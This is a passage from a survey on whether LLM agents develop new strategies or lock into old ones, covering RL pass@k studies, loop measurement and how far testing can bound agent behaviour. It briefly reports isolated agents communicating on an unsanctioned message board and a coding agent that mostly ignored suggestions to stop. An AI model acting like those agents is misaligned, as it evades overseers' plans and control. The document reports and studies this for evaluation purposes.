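The same experiments tested keeping several designs instead of only the best one. The search sorted warriors by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best one in each category. This meant a mediocre warrior could survive long enough to lead to a better one. When the team put all warriors in a single category, only the overall best survived, and the results got worse, especially in later rounds. Because the researchers varied the selection rule, this is more direct evidence that the rule matters than the ten-week research project provided. But the model only wrote and edited programs, and didn't plan a long project of its own.

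The model also did much better when it searched with feedback. A single warrior written without search beat 1.7% of the human-written warriors on average, and eight attempts together beat 22.1%. When the team ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, the resulting specialists together beat 89.1%. This fits the view that seeing results helps a model reach new solutions. But each search had 1,000 steps, so the comparison with eight fresh attempts doesn't show that more fresh attempts would have failed.

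### Training the model during a run

All these methods leave the model's weights unchanged. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a small set of weights to the model and updated them while the agent worked. Every five steps, they trained the added weights to predict recent text from the run, which could be the agent's message, the latest result from its environment or a summary of progress. The added weights lasted until the end of the task.

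Training an agent on text about its own actions can help it retain what it has learned, but it can also reinforce a bad habit. If the agent repeats a failed action, training on text about that action makes it more likely to produce similar text, which goes into the next update. The researchers measured how many words each update shared with earlier ones and found that this overlap rose early and stayed high in failed runs. They don't claim that repetition alone caused the failures.

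Their remedy gives repeated phrases less influence on training. If f is the number of times that a phrase containing a token appeared in earlier updates, the token's weight is

w = max(w_min, 1/(1 + f)),

where w_min is a fixed minimum. If a token belongs to several phrases, f is the highest count. A token in a new phrase has weight 1, and one in a phrase that has appeared three times has weight ¼, unless the minimum is higher. The agent can therefore still learn from a new observation inside a repetitive message.

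In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 50.7% of tasks without training on its own messages, 53.1% with it, and 55.7% when that training gave repeated phrases less weight. Gemma-3-12B succeeded in 22.4% of tasks without training on results from its environment, 21.7% with ordinary training on them, and 25.0% with the weighting. Success at fixing software bugs also rose by up to 4.9 percentage points.

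The ALFWorld averages have standard errors of about one to two points, so the small drop for Gemma is weak evidence that ordinary updates do harm. The results also show little sign of new abilities. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, started at 1.9%, and no version of the method raised it above 5.5%. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that training during a run mainly preserves what a model can already do.

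### New strategies or a later plateau

The remedies provide different combinations of fresh starts, selection and memory:

| Method | Fresh context | How it selects | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork-and-flush | At fixed points in the run | By score, after parallel attempts | The best agent's files |
| Engram | For each new agent | Each agent decides what to pursue | Programs, logs and notes |
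| Varied first ideas | No | By score, after testing | Earlier ideas and results |
| Rehearse | No | By comparison, before testing | Changes and their outcomes |
| Digital Red Queen | For each edit | By battles with past champions | Past champions and varied candidates |
| Training during a run | No | No selection between ideas | Recent experience, in added weights |

Outside material can supply an idea that the model wouldn't have proposed. This may partly explain why the research agent that got access to papers took new directions, as did the Moltbook agents whose owners gave them new subjects. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes an agent that builds research proposals by transforming concepts from earlier papers. The methods it proposed were more novel than those from a single prompt or from The AI Scientist, an automated research system, but not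 significantly more novel than those of another idea-generating agent. A person can also choose the problem. When Terwiesch and colleagues did this and let the model propose products to solve it, the ideas had a diversity of 0.739, well above the diversity when the model kept revising its own ideas.

The results from fork-and-flush, Engram and the two scaffolds for o3 suggest that some narrow runs may not be due to a limit in the model. But none of these studies shows that new strategies keep appearing indefinitely. In Rehearse, the ordinary agent largely levelled off after experiment 50 on nanochat while the improved one kept gaining, but the searches stopped at experiment 100. Fork-and-flush reached better scores within a fixed budget, and nobody ran it longer to see whether later rounds would keep reaching new regions of the search space. A stronger test would run it longer and compare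 the late strategies with those from many fresh runs.

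## Whether training adds strategies or only favours some the model already had

A model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, though some experiments update them while the agent works. Without outside help, an agent can therefore use only what it learned in training and what it has learned during the run. The dispute is over how much an agent can do with the two combined.

Reinforcement learning is a useful test case because the model makes thousands of attempts and its weights change in response to the results. If even this training only makes the model use some of its old strategies more often, an agent seems less likely to develop new ones in a single run with fixed weights. If training does produce new strategies, a model can learn them from feedback on its own attempts.

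### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, a problem can count as solved even if the model rarely gets it right, so the score better reflects what the model can do at all.

To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

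pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a test has two problems and a model attempts each ten times. Before training, it solves the first problem twice and the second once. After training, it solves the first problem eight times and never solves the second.

| k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 40% |
| 2 | 29% | 49% |
| 5 | 64% | 50% |
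| 10 | 100% | 50% |

At k = 5, for example, the untrained model scores 1 − 56/252 = 78% on the first problem and 1 − 126/252 = 50% on the second, averaging 64%. Training more than doubled the model's accuracy, but the model could no longer solve a problem that it had occasionally solved before.

### The original models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied training in which software checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

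The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved.

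The gap grew with further training. On a held-out set of mathematics problems, 450 training steps raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%.

The crossing is less universal than Yue and colleagues suggest, however. When they compared six training algorithms at k = 256, three of the trained models scored slightly above the original on the held-out set, and all six did on another test, MATH500. The largest lead was only 1.2 points, so the models are best described as about level. This still suggests that training added little, but it is weaker evidence that training removes abilities.

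With hundreds of attempts, a model might also reach a correct answer by luck. The team read the original model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six clear cases. They also argue that the original model already contained the trained model's reasoning, because it assigned that reasoning a high probability, but they tested this on only two problems.

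A small model trained on a stronger model's solutions scored higher at every k. The limit therefore seems to apply to models learning from their own attempts, not to training in general.

### Longer training

Liu and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025. Their method, ProRL, continues reinforcement learning for longer and takes steps to keep the model exploring. They argued that the crossing appears mainly in fields where the original model had a lot of training, and that reinforcement learning can add abilities elsewhere.

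Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question, including on puzzles that Liu and colleagues had highlighted as hard for the original model. ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested on three types of puzzle, but the original model caught up or overtook it on others. In a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions on the first attempt and the original model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. In a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and the original model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% and the original model 40%.

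Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the original model never solved, and failed on 175 that the original had solved. Most of the gains (39) were outside mathematics, which partly fits the argument about less familiar fields, but so were 113 of the losses. Some of the gains and losses are due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts on average may not solve it in a given set of 10,000.

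### Why new solutions are hard to learn

An explanation for these small gains comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates how strongly to encourage or discourage that attempt:

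Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ is the average reward, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a value of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every value is 0, and the problem's rewards have no effect on the weights. The algorithm therefore learns nothing from the very problems that are most likely to need a new strategy.

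To address this, the team gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then trained it with reinforcement learning, and did this three times. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new reasoning may have come from the teacher, so this is evidence that a little outside help can improve results a lot, but not that the models invented strategies themselves. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when they are rewarded for correct attempts.

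Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion that training adds nothing. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts on average, its pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, is roughly 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise the score, but it can concentrate the model on a few solutions. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. A larger number became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell, which hid the gains.

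When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model's pass@256 rose above the original model's on harder tests. Their algorithm penalised every failure, so the model could learn to avoid wrong answers even when it had found no right one. A refined version matched or beat the original model's pass@256 on four tests, but the gain was at most 0.4 points on three of them. The 10-point gain on the fourth, AIME 2025, equals three more problems out of 30.

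### Agents that use tools

Yue and colleagues suggested that training might achieve more if models could act over many turns and learn from the results. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this with a search agent in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). Some questions asked for facts such as the nationality of a film's director, which the agent could search for only after finding the director's name. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and gave each version of the model 64 attempts at 100 new questions of this kind, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

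This time the curves crossed in the other direction, with the trained agent slightly worse at k = 1 (33.5% versus 36.3%) but ahead at k = 64, where it solved 81 questions against the original's 77. It gained five questions the original had missed and lost one the original had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The team says the improvement is specific to questions where one search depends on another, but the trained agent also gained five and lost one on questions with two independent searches.

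They also counted how many different sequences of search queries each agent used in its 64 attempts. The original agent averaged 40.1, the one trained with reinforcement learning 45.5, and one trained to imitate expert examples 14.7. This isn't a count of strategies, because different sequences may be different wordings of the same plan. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the agent favour its more successful strategies "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". If they are right, an agent can solve new questions without having any new strategies.

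*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent advantage across four kinds of task, including programming, database queries and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. The trained agents stayed ahead as k increased, but with a tight limit on turns their lead shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

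To find out why, the team put both versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those in FrozenLake. When the team inserted a mistake just beforehand, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly made the agent better at recovering from errors, which is useful in long interactions. But an agent can recover from an error without changing strategy, and the study didn't measure how often agents switched strategies.

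The original model also assigned similar probabilities to the trained model's individual actions and to its own, but whole successful runs were far more probable under the trained model. Both can be true because improvements at each step compound over a run. If an agent has a 50% chance of choosing a suitable action at each of 20 steps, it gets all of them right about once in a million runs. At 90% per step, it does so 12% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that by improving steps a model can already do, training lets it build lines of reasoning that it couldn't produce before. Whether a new sequence of familiar steps counts as a new strategy depends on how finely strategies are classified.

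### What pass@k cannot show

Pass@k counts a correct answer the same whether the model used a new strategy or an old one. Suppose a model used to solve a geometry problem with coordinates, and after training it also finds a short argument from symmetry. If its pass@k on that problem was already 100%, the new strategy doesn't change the score. Pass@k can also rise without any new strategy, for example if the model solves another problem because it makes fewer mistakes with coordinates.

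A more direct test would sort correct solutions by strategy and compare the lists before and after training. Yue and colleagues read some solutions, but only to check that they were sound. The studies also used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether the largest models behave the same way.

### When training discourages useful questions

Reinforcement learning can leave an agent with poor habits even as its score rises. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to ask for information, such as one that questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. The agent must ask informative questions and update its beliefs from the answers, but it receives a reward only at the end.

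An agent that is bad at asking questions can stay bad at using the answers, and vice versa. If the agent makes little use of the answers, a good question improves the result no more than a bad one, so training doesn't reinforce good questions. If the questions are poor, the answers contain little useful information, and the agent can't learn to use them. The team calls this information self-locking.

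They also describe it mathematically. Let I be the information that the agent's questions would give an ideal reasoner, and C the amount that the agent itself absorbs. When both are low, a small training step of size η can raise them by at most about

ΔI ≤ ηαC and ΔC ≤ η(β₁I + β₂C),

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. The smaller I and C are, the less either can improve. The result rests on several assumptions, and it implies that escape is slow, not that it is impossible.

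One test of how much the medical agent relied on its patient replaced every answer with "Unknown". This lowered accuracy from 41.25% to 30.5% before training, but only from 61% to 55.5% afterwards, so the patient's answers added about half as much accuracy after training. The trained agent also stuck more firmly to its first judgement.

The proposed remedy, AReW, labels individual steps during training. A question gets a positive label if it produces new information and a negative one if it doesn't. A belief update gets a positive label if the agent becomes more confident in the correct answer. If a run has P positive and N negative labels, AReW adds λ/P to the training value of each positive step and subtracts λ/N from that of each negative one, where λ sets the adjustment's strength. These changes add up to zero, so they shift credit between steps without changing the final reward.

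In the main comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, the medical agent scored 50.5% with ordinary training and 61.25% with AReW. AReW also raised the score on a hard troubleshooting task from 21.3% to 42.3%, and on a task about guessing a user's preferences from 18.3% to 80.3%. The labels don't have to be perfect, but errors can lower the score a lot. With 10% of the labels reversed at random, the preference score dropped to 40%, yet with 20% reversed it was 65%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

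The team also trained a customer-service agent that could repair telephone problems with its own tools or guide the customer through the repair. With ordinary training, it increasingly guided the customer and used its own tools less. This worked in some cases, but the agent struggled when the repair required its own tools. With AReW, it kept using those tools, and its average reward was 0.50, compared with 0.20 under ordinary training. Ordinary training had favoured the approach that succeeded first, much as an agent can keep repeating its first strategy during a run.

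## What this means for relying on agents

An agent with a small, stable set of strategies is easier to predict and test, but it can waste its whole budget on a task where none of them works. An agent that keeps finding new strategies can solve more tasks, but tests run beforehand cover less of what it will do.

Suppose two agents each get 100 tasks, with ten attempts per task. The first agent has one strategy, which solves 80 tasks, and it uses all ten attempts on each of the other 20, wasting 200 attempts. The second solves the same 80 in the same way and 15 more with approaches that never came up in testing. If a solved task is worth $1 and a harmful surprise costs $50, the second agent is the better choice only if fewer than one in 50 of its new approaches does harm. That rate can't be estimated from the tests because the new approaches didn't appear in them.

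### Consistent agents can be consistently wrong

It is tempting to treat an agent that does the same thing every time as reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep consistency separate from success. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is

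(2p − 1)².

This is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails.

The agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which would make them both more capable and harder to predict, but they didn't count how many ways each model had. They also note that following a consistent path is useful for audits but may be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

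Consistent behaviour tends to go with correct answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs by four models. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where a model's runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% where they followed four or more. Easy questions probably explain part of this gap, since they lead to both consistent behaviour and correct answers. On the hardest questions, which most of the models got wrong, a model behaved consistently in 61 cases and gave a wrong answer in 52 of them. A high error rate is unsurprising on such questions, but consistency was clearly no sign of a correct answer there.

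### Steps lost to loops

The most visible cost of repetition is the number of steps an agent spends on actions that have already failed. *TIDE* (2026) measures this with a loop ratio. A cycle is a stretch of a run that starts and ends in the same state, with no other state repeated in between. An action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A cycle counts as a loop if it exactly repeats the cycle just before it, and

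loop ratio = actions in loops / all actions.

For example, in the grid game FrozenLake, an agent at the edge might try to step off the grid five times in a row. The first attempt is a cycle and the next four are loops. If the run has 20 actions, the loop ratio is 4/20, or 20%.

The study also measures how quickly agents solve tasks. If P(t) is the share of tasks solved within t turns and the limit is t_max turns, the score is the average height of the curve P(t):

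AUV = (1/t_max) Σ [P(t) + P(t+1)] / 2,

where the sum runs from t = 0 to t_max − 1. The score is higher when an agent solves more tasks or solves them sooner. The table shows six of the 17 models on FrozenLake, including those with the highest and lowest loop ratios.

| Model | Loop ratio | Tasks solved | AUV (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 6% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 61% | 49.0 |
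| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 59% | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 9.5% | 44% | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 12% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 97% | 73.1 |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct spent almost a third of its actions in loops, compared with a median of 5.3% across the 17 models. *TIDE* reports that larger models in the same family loop less, but the larger Qwen model in the table looped slightly more than the smaller one. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the larger model did loop much less (5.7% versus 36.7%).

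For each of four models, tasks with higher loop ratios had lower AUV scores. This correlation doesn't show how much the loops themselves reduced performance. A hard task can cause both loops and slow progress, and an agent that solves a task early has little time left to loop. The relationship is weaker across models, since both Qwen models looped far more than Llama-3.3-70B and solved more tasks. A better test would be to interrupt loops in a random half of the runs and check whether those agents solved more.

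Some loops also have little to do with a lack of strategies. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, the model UI-TARS-72B-DPO had an AUV of 26.3 in runs without loops and 5.3 in runs with them. About half of the actions in its loops were clicks, so the agent may often have had a sensible plan but kept missing the button.

The strongest models hardly looped, but a loop ratio of zero doesn't rule out lock-in. The agent that trained 14 versions of a model with the same method would probably score close to zero, because each version left it in a new state.

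### A job with few decisions

A narrow set of strategies is enough for some jobs. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, studied agents that help simulated customers with phone problems. These agents can look up an account, run one of 14 checks, fix a fault, take a payment, hand the customer to a human or close the case. Their wording varies widely, but their decisions depend on only a few facts.

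Vatsa and Eiers combined these facts into a "decision state", which records the kind of problem, whether the phone works yet, anything that prevents a fix, and the next unmade check on a fixed list. They then read 1,721 training conversations, with 29,264 agent turns, in the order they collected them, and counted how many different states had appeared. They did the same for the full records of which checks an agent had made and for the agent's messages.

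| Measure | Different values in training | Last 100 training conversations with a new value | Test conversations with an unseen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision state | 69 | 0 | 2 of 965 |
| Record of checks | 2,664 | 59 | 518 of 965 |
| Agent's messages | 18,254 | 99 | Not reported |

The same conversations therefore seem to cover almost all the possibilities when described coarsely, but to leave many unexplored when described in more detail. The coarse description, the decision state, is still useful because it contains nearly everything the agent needs to choose its next move.

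#### Replacing the model's decisions

To show this, Vatsa and Eiers estimated from past cases how common each fault was and how many customer turns each check took. They used these estimates to order the checks, favouring faults that were likely and quick to check. A program then made the decisions and called the language model only when the state didn't determine what to send. They call the combination a Bellman language model, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

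In one test of 114 cases, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 by itself and 109 with the program, while its calls per conversation fell from 20.9 to 1.5. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 110 by itself and 112 with the program, and its calls fell from 16.9 to 0.25. In another test, the program solved 90 of 114 cases without any language model.

The order of the checks mattered little in that second test. Qwen solved 102 cases with the calculated order and 97 with a random one. Most of the gain came from making every relevant check, so a reliable routine helped more here than a wider range of strategies. When Qwen worked alone, it usually failed by handing the customer to a human while there were still checks to try.

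This isn't evidence that agents in general have a fixed repertoire. The job came with a short list of moves, and the simulated customers may vary less than real ones. The count also covers the situations an agent meets, so it could miss something new that the agent does in a familiar situation. Vatsa and Eiers also tested an agent on bugs in SymPy, an open-source mathematics library, where the state determined only 15% to 22% of the agent's turns, compared with 98% of Opus's turns in the phone cases. Most of the SymPy work was writing code, and the program didn't significantly raise the success rate.

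#### An agent that behaves differently

The training conversations came from Qwen and Opus, mostly making their own choices. On one set of 114 test cases, Qwen working the same way never reached an unseen decision state. When Vatsa and Eiers gave it a checklist and let it reason before answering, it reached an unseen state in 24 of the 114 conversations.

The tasks and tools were the same, so the change must have come from the agent's behaviour. A likely reason is that agents making their own choices often skip a check near the top of the list, which leaves them in the same few states. An agent that follows the list gets further down it and reaches states that the earlier agents rarely or never reached.

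### What a test can promise

If n independent runs show no new behaviour, a tester can be roughly 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of future runs would show any, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 5%. When some behaviours have appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate gives the likely share of runs that would show something new, rather than an upper limit.

The last 179 training conversations in the phone study contained no new decision state, which gives an upper limit of 3/179, or 1.7%, on the share of conversations that reach one. This limit depends partly on the order of the conversations. When Vatsa and Eiers shuffled them 200 times, the final stretch without a new state usually lasted between 18 and 677 conversations, giving limits from 17% down to 0.4%. The test conversations are better evidence, and only 0.2% of them reached an unseen state.

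Even at a rate as low as 1.7%, a company that handles 10,000 conversations a day could have 170 a day that reach a state its tests never covered. Most of these might be harmless, but the company couldn't know this from the tests alone.

#### If the repertoire is fixed

If an agent only reuses a fixed set of strategies, testers can replace one long run with many short ones. After 300 short runs without a new strategy, a tester could conclude that fewer than 1% of further runs would probably show one. Some rare strategies might remain unseen, but the tester could reasonably expect the end of a long run to look much like the short runs.

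#### If agents keep adding strategies

If an agent keeps developing new strategies, short test runs cover only the early part of a long run. Suppose a tester has 300 hours of agent time, and the agent will later work for 50 hours at a stretch. With 300 one-hour runs, the tester can put a tight upper bound on how often unexpected behavior occurs in the first hour, but can't bound how often it occurs in the fiftieth.

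The tester could use the 300 hours for six full-length runs instead. Most of these would probably show new strategies, so the tester would need to count how many include a harmful one. Even if none does, the true share of harmful runs could be as high as 39%, because at that rate six harmless runs in a row would still occur 5% of the time. Long tests cover the right period, but few people can run enough of them to rule out rare problems.

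#### If the setup decides

If behaviour depends on the setup, the limit holds only for the setup tested. The calculation assumes that future runs resemble the test runs, and many ordinary changes break this assumption. A new model may often use approaches that the old one rarely used. A new tool allows actions that were impossible in earlier runs. Even if the model and tools stay the same, a longer run gives the agent results and notes that it never had during testing.

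A checklist and some extra reasoning raised the share of conversations with unseen states from zero to 21%, or 24 conversations, so a limit can quickly stop holding. Vatsa and Eiers restart their count when the mix of tasks changes, and it makes sense to restart it when the agent changes too. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because databases, data formats and tools change after an agent goes into use.

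Agents may also find options that the designers of a setup overlooked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, which their evaluators had not planned for.

### Practical consequences

#### Report behaviour as well as scores

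Agents with similar success rates can differ greatly in how consistently they behave. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a system built on GPT-4o with one built on a Llama model. They solved similar shares of their tasks, but their behavioural consistency differed by a factor of more than ten. A buyer who saw only the success rates would have missed this difference. This is a single comparison, so the paper rightly draws only limited conclusions from it.

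A useful test report would therefore include how often the agent switched strategies, how often it returned to an earlier one, and how many steps it spent in loops. It should also state what counts as a strategy. Evaluators can measure much of this without new runs. *TIDE* calculated loop ratios for desktop agents from existing logs, and researchers have also labelled strategies in saved records.

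Reporting where repeated runs diverge also helps. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's actions only at points where several of its runs had reached the same state. When a task the agent solved was paired with one it failed, the solved task had the higher consistency score about 81% of the time. Testers can compare runs this way to find the decisions that need a closer look.

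#### Test at the length of intended use

Short tests can make an agent look more or less flexible than it would be over a long run. In the Kaggle study, Codex changed direction far more often in two very short runs than in the longest ones. But an agent that seems settled after an hour may try something new once it has a day's results to build on.

Short runs are still useful because they can show the range of openings with little compute. Yagubyan (2026) found in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* that 60% of the differences between repeated runs began in the first two steps. A reasonable plan is to use many short runs to learn how an agent starts and a few full-length runs to look for late changes. The full-length runs should have the same memory, tools and budget as the real job.

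#### Decide who may reopen a strategy

Before a long run, someone should decide who can abandon the current strategy and when. Agents often keep going after progress has stopped, and software meant to detect a plateau can miss it, so it is safer to schedule a review in advance.

Whoever decides when an agent should stop needs the power to stop it. An early version of the SymPy program only suggested when the coding agent should stop, and the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions. A version that stopped the agent directly cut token use by 36.5%. However, more than half of that saving came from 12 runs that were abandoned at the first step, so giving a program this power can also end an approach too soon.

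The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do. In a research project with a clear score and no outside effects, the software can force a fresh start or a different method without asking anyone. In customer service, where a new approach might involve someone's money, the agent could choose freely among approved moves and ask a person before trying anything else. The phone program used a less strict rule for handing a customer to a human. If checks remained, it blocked the hand-off and listed them for the model, but it allowed the hand-off after three such requests.
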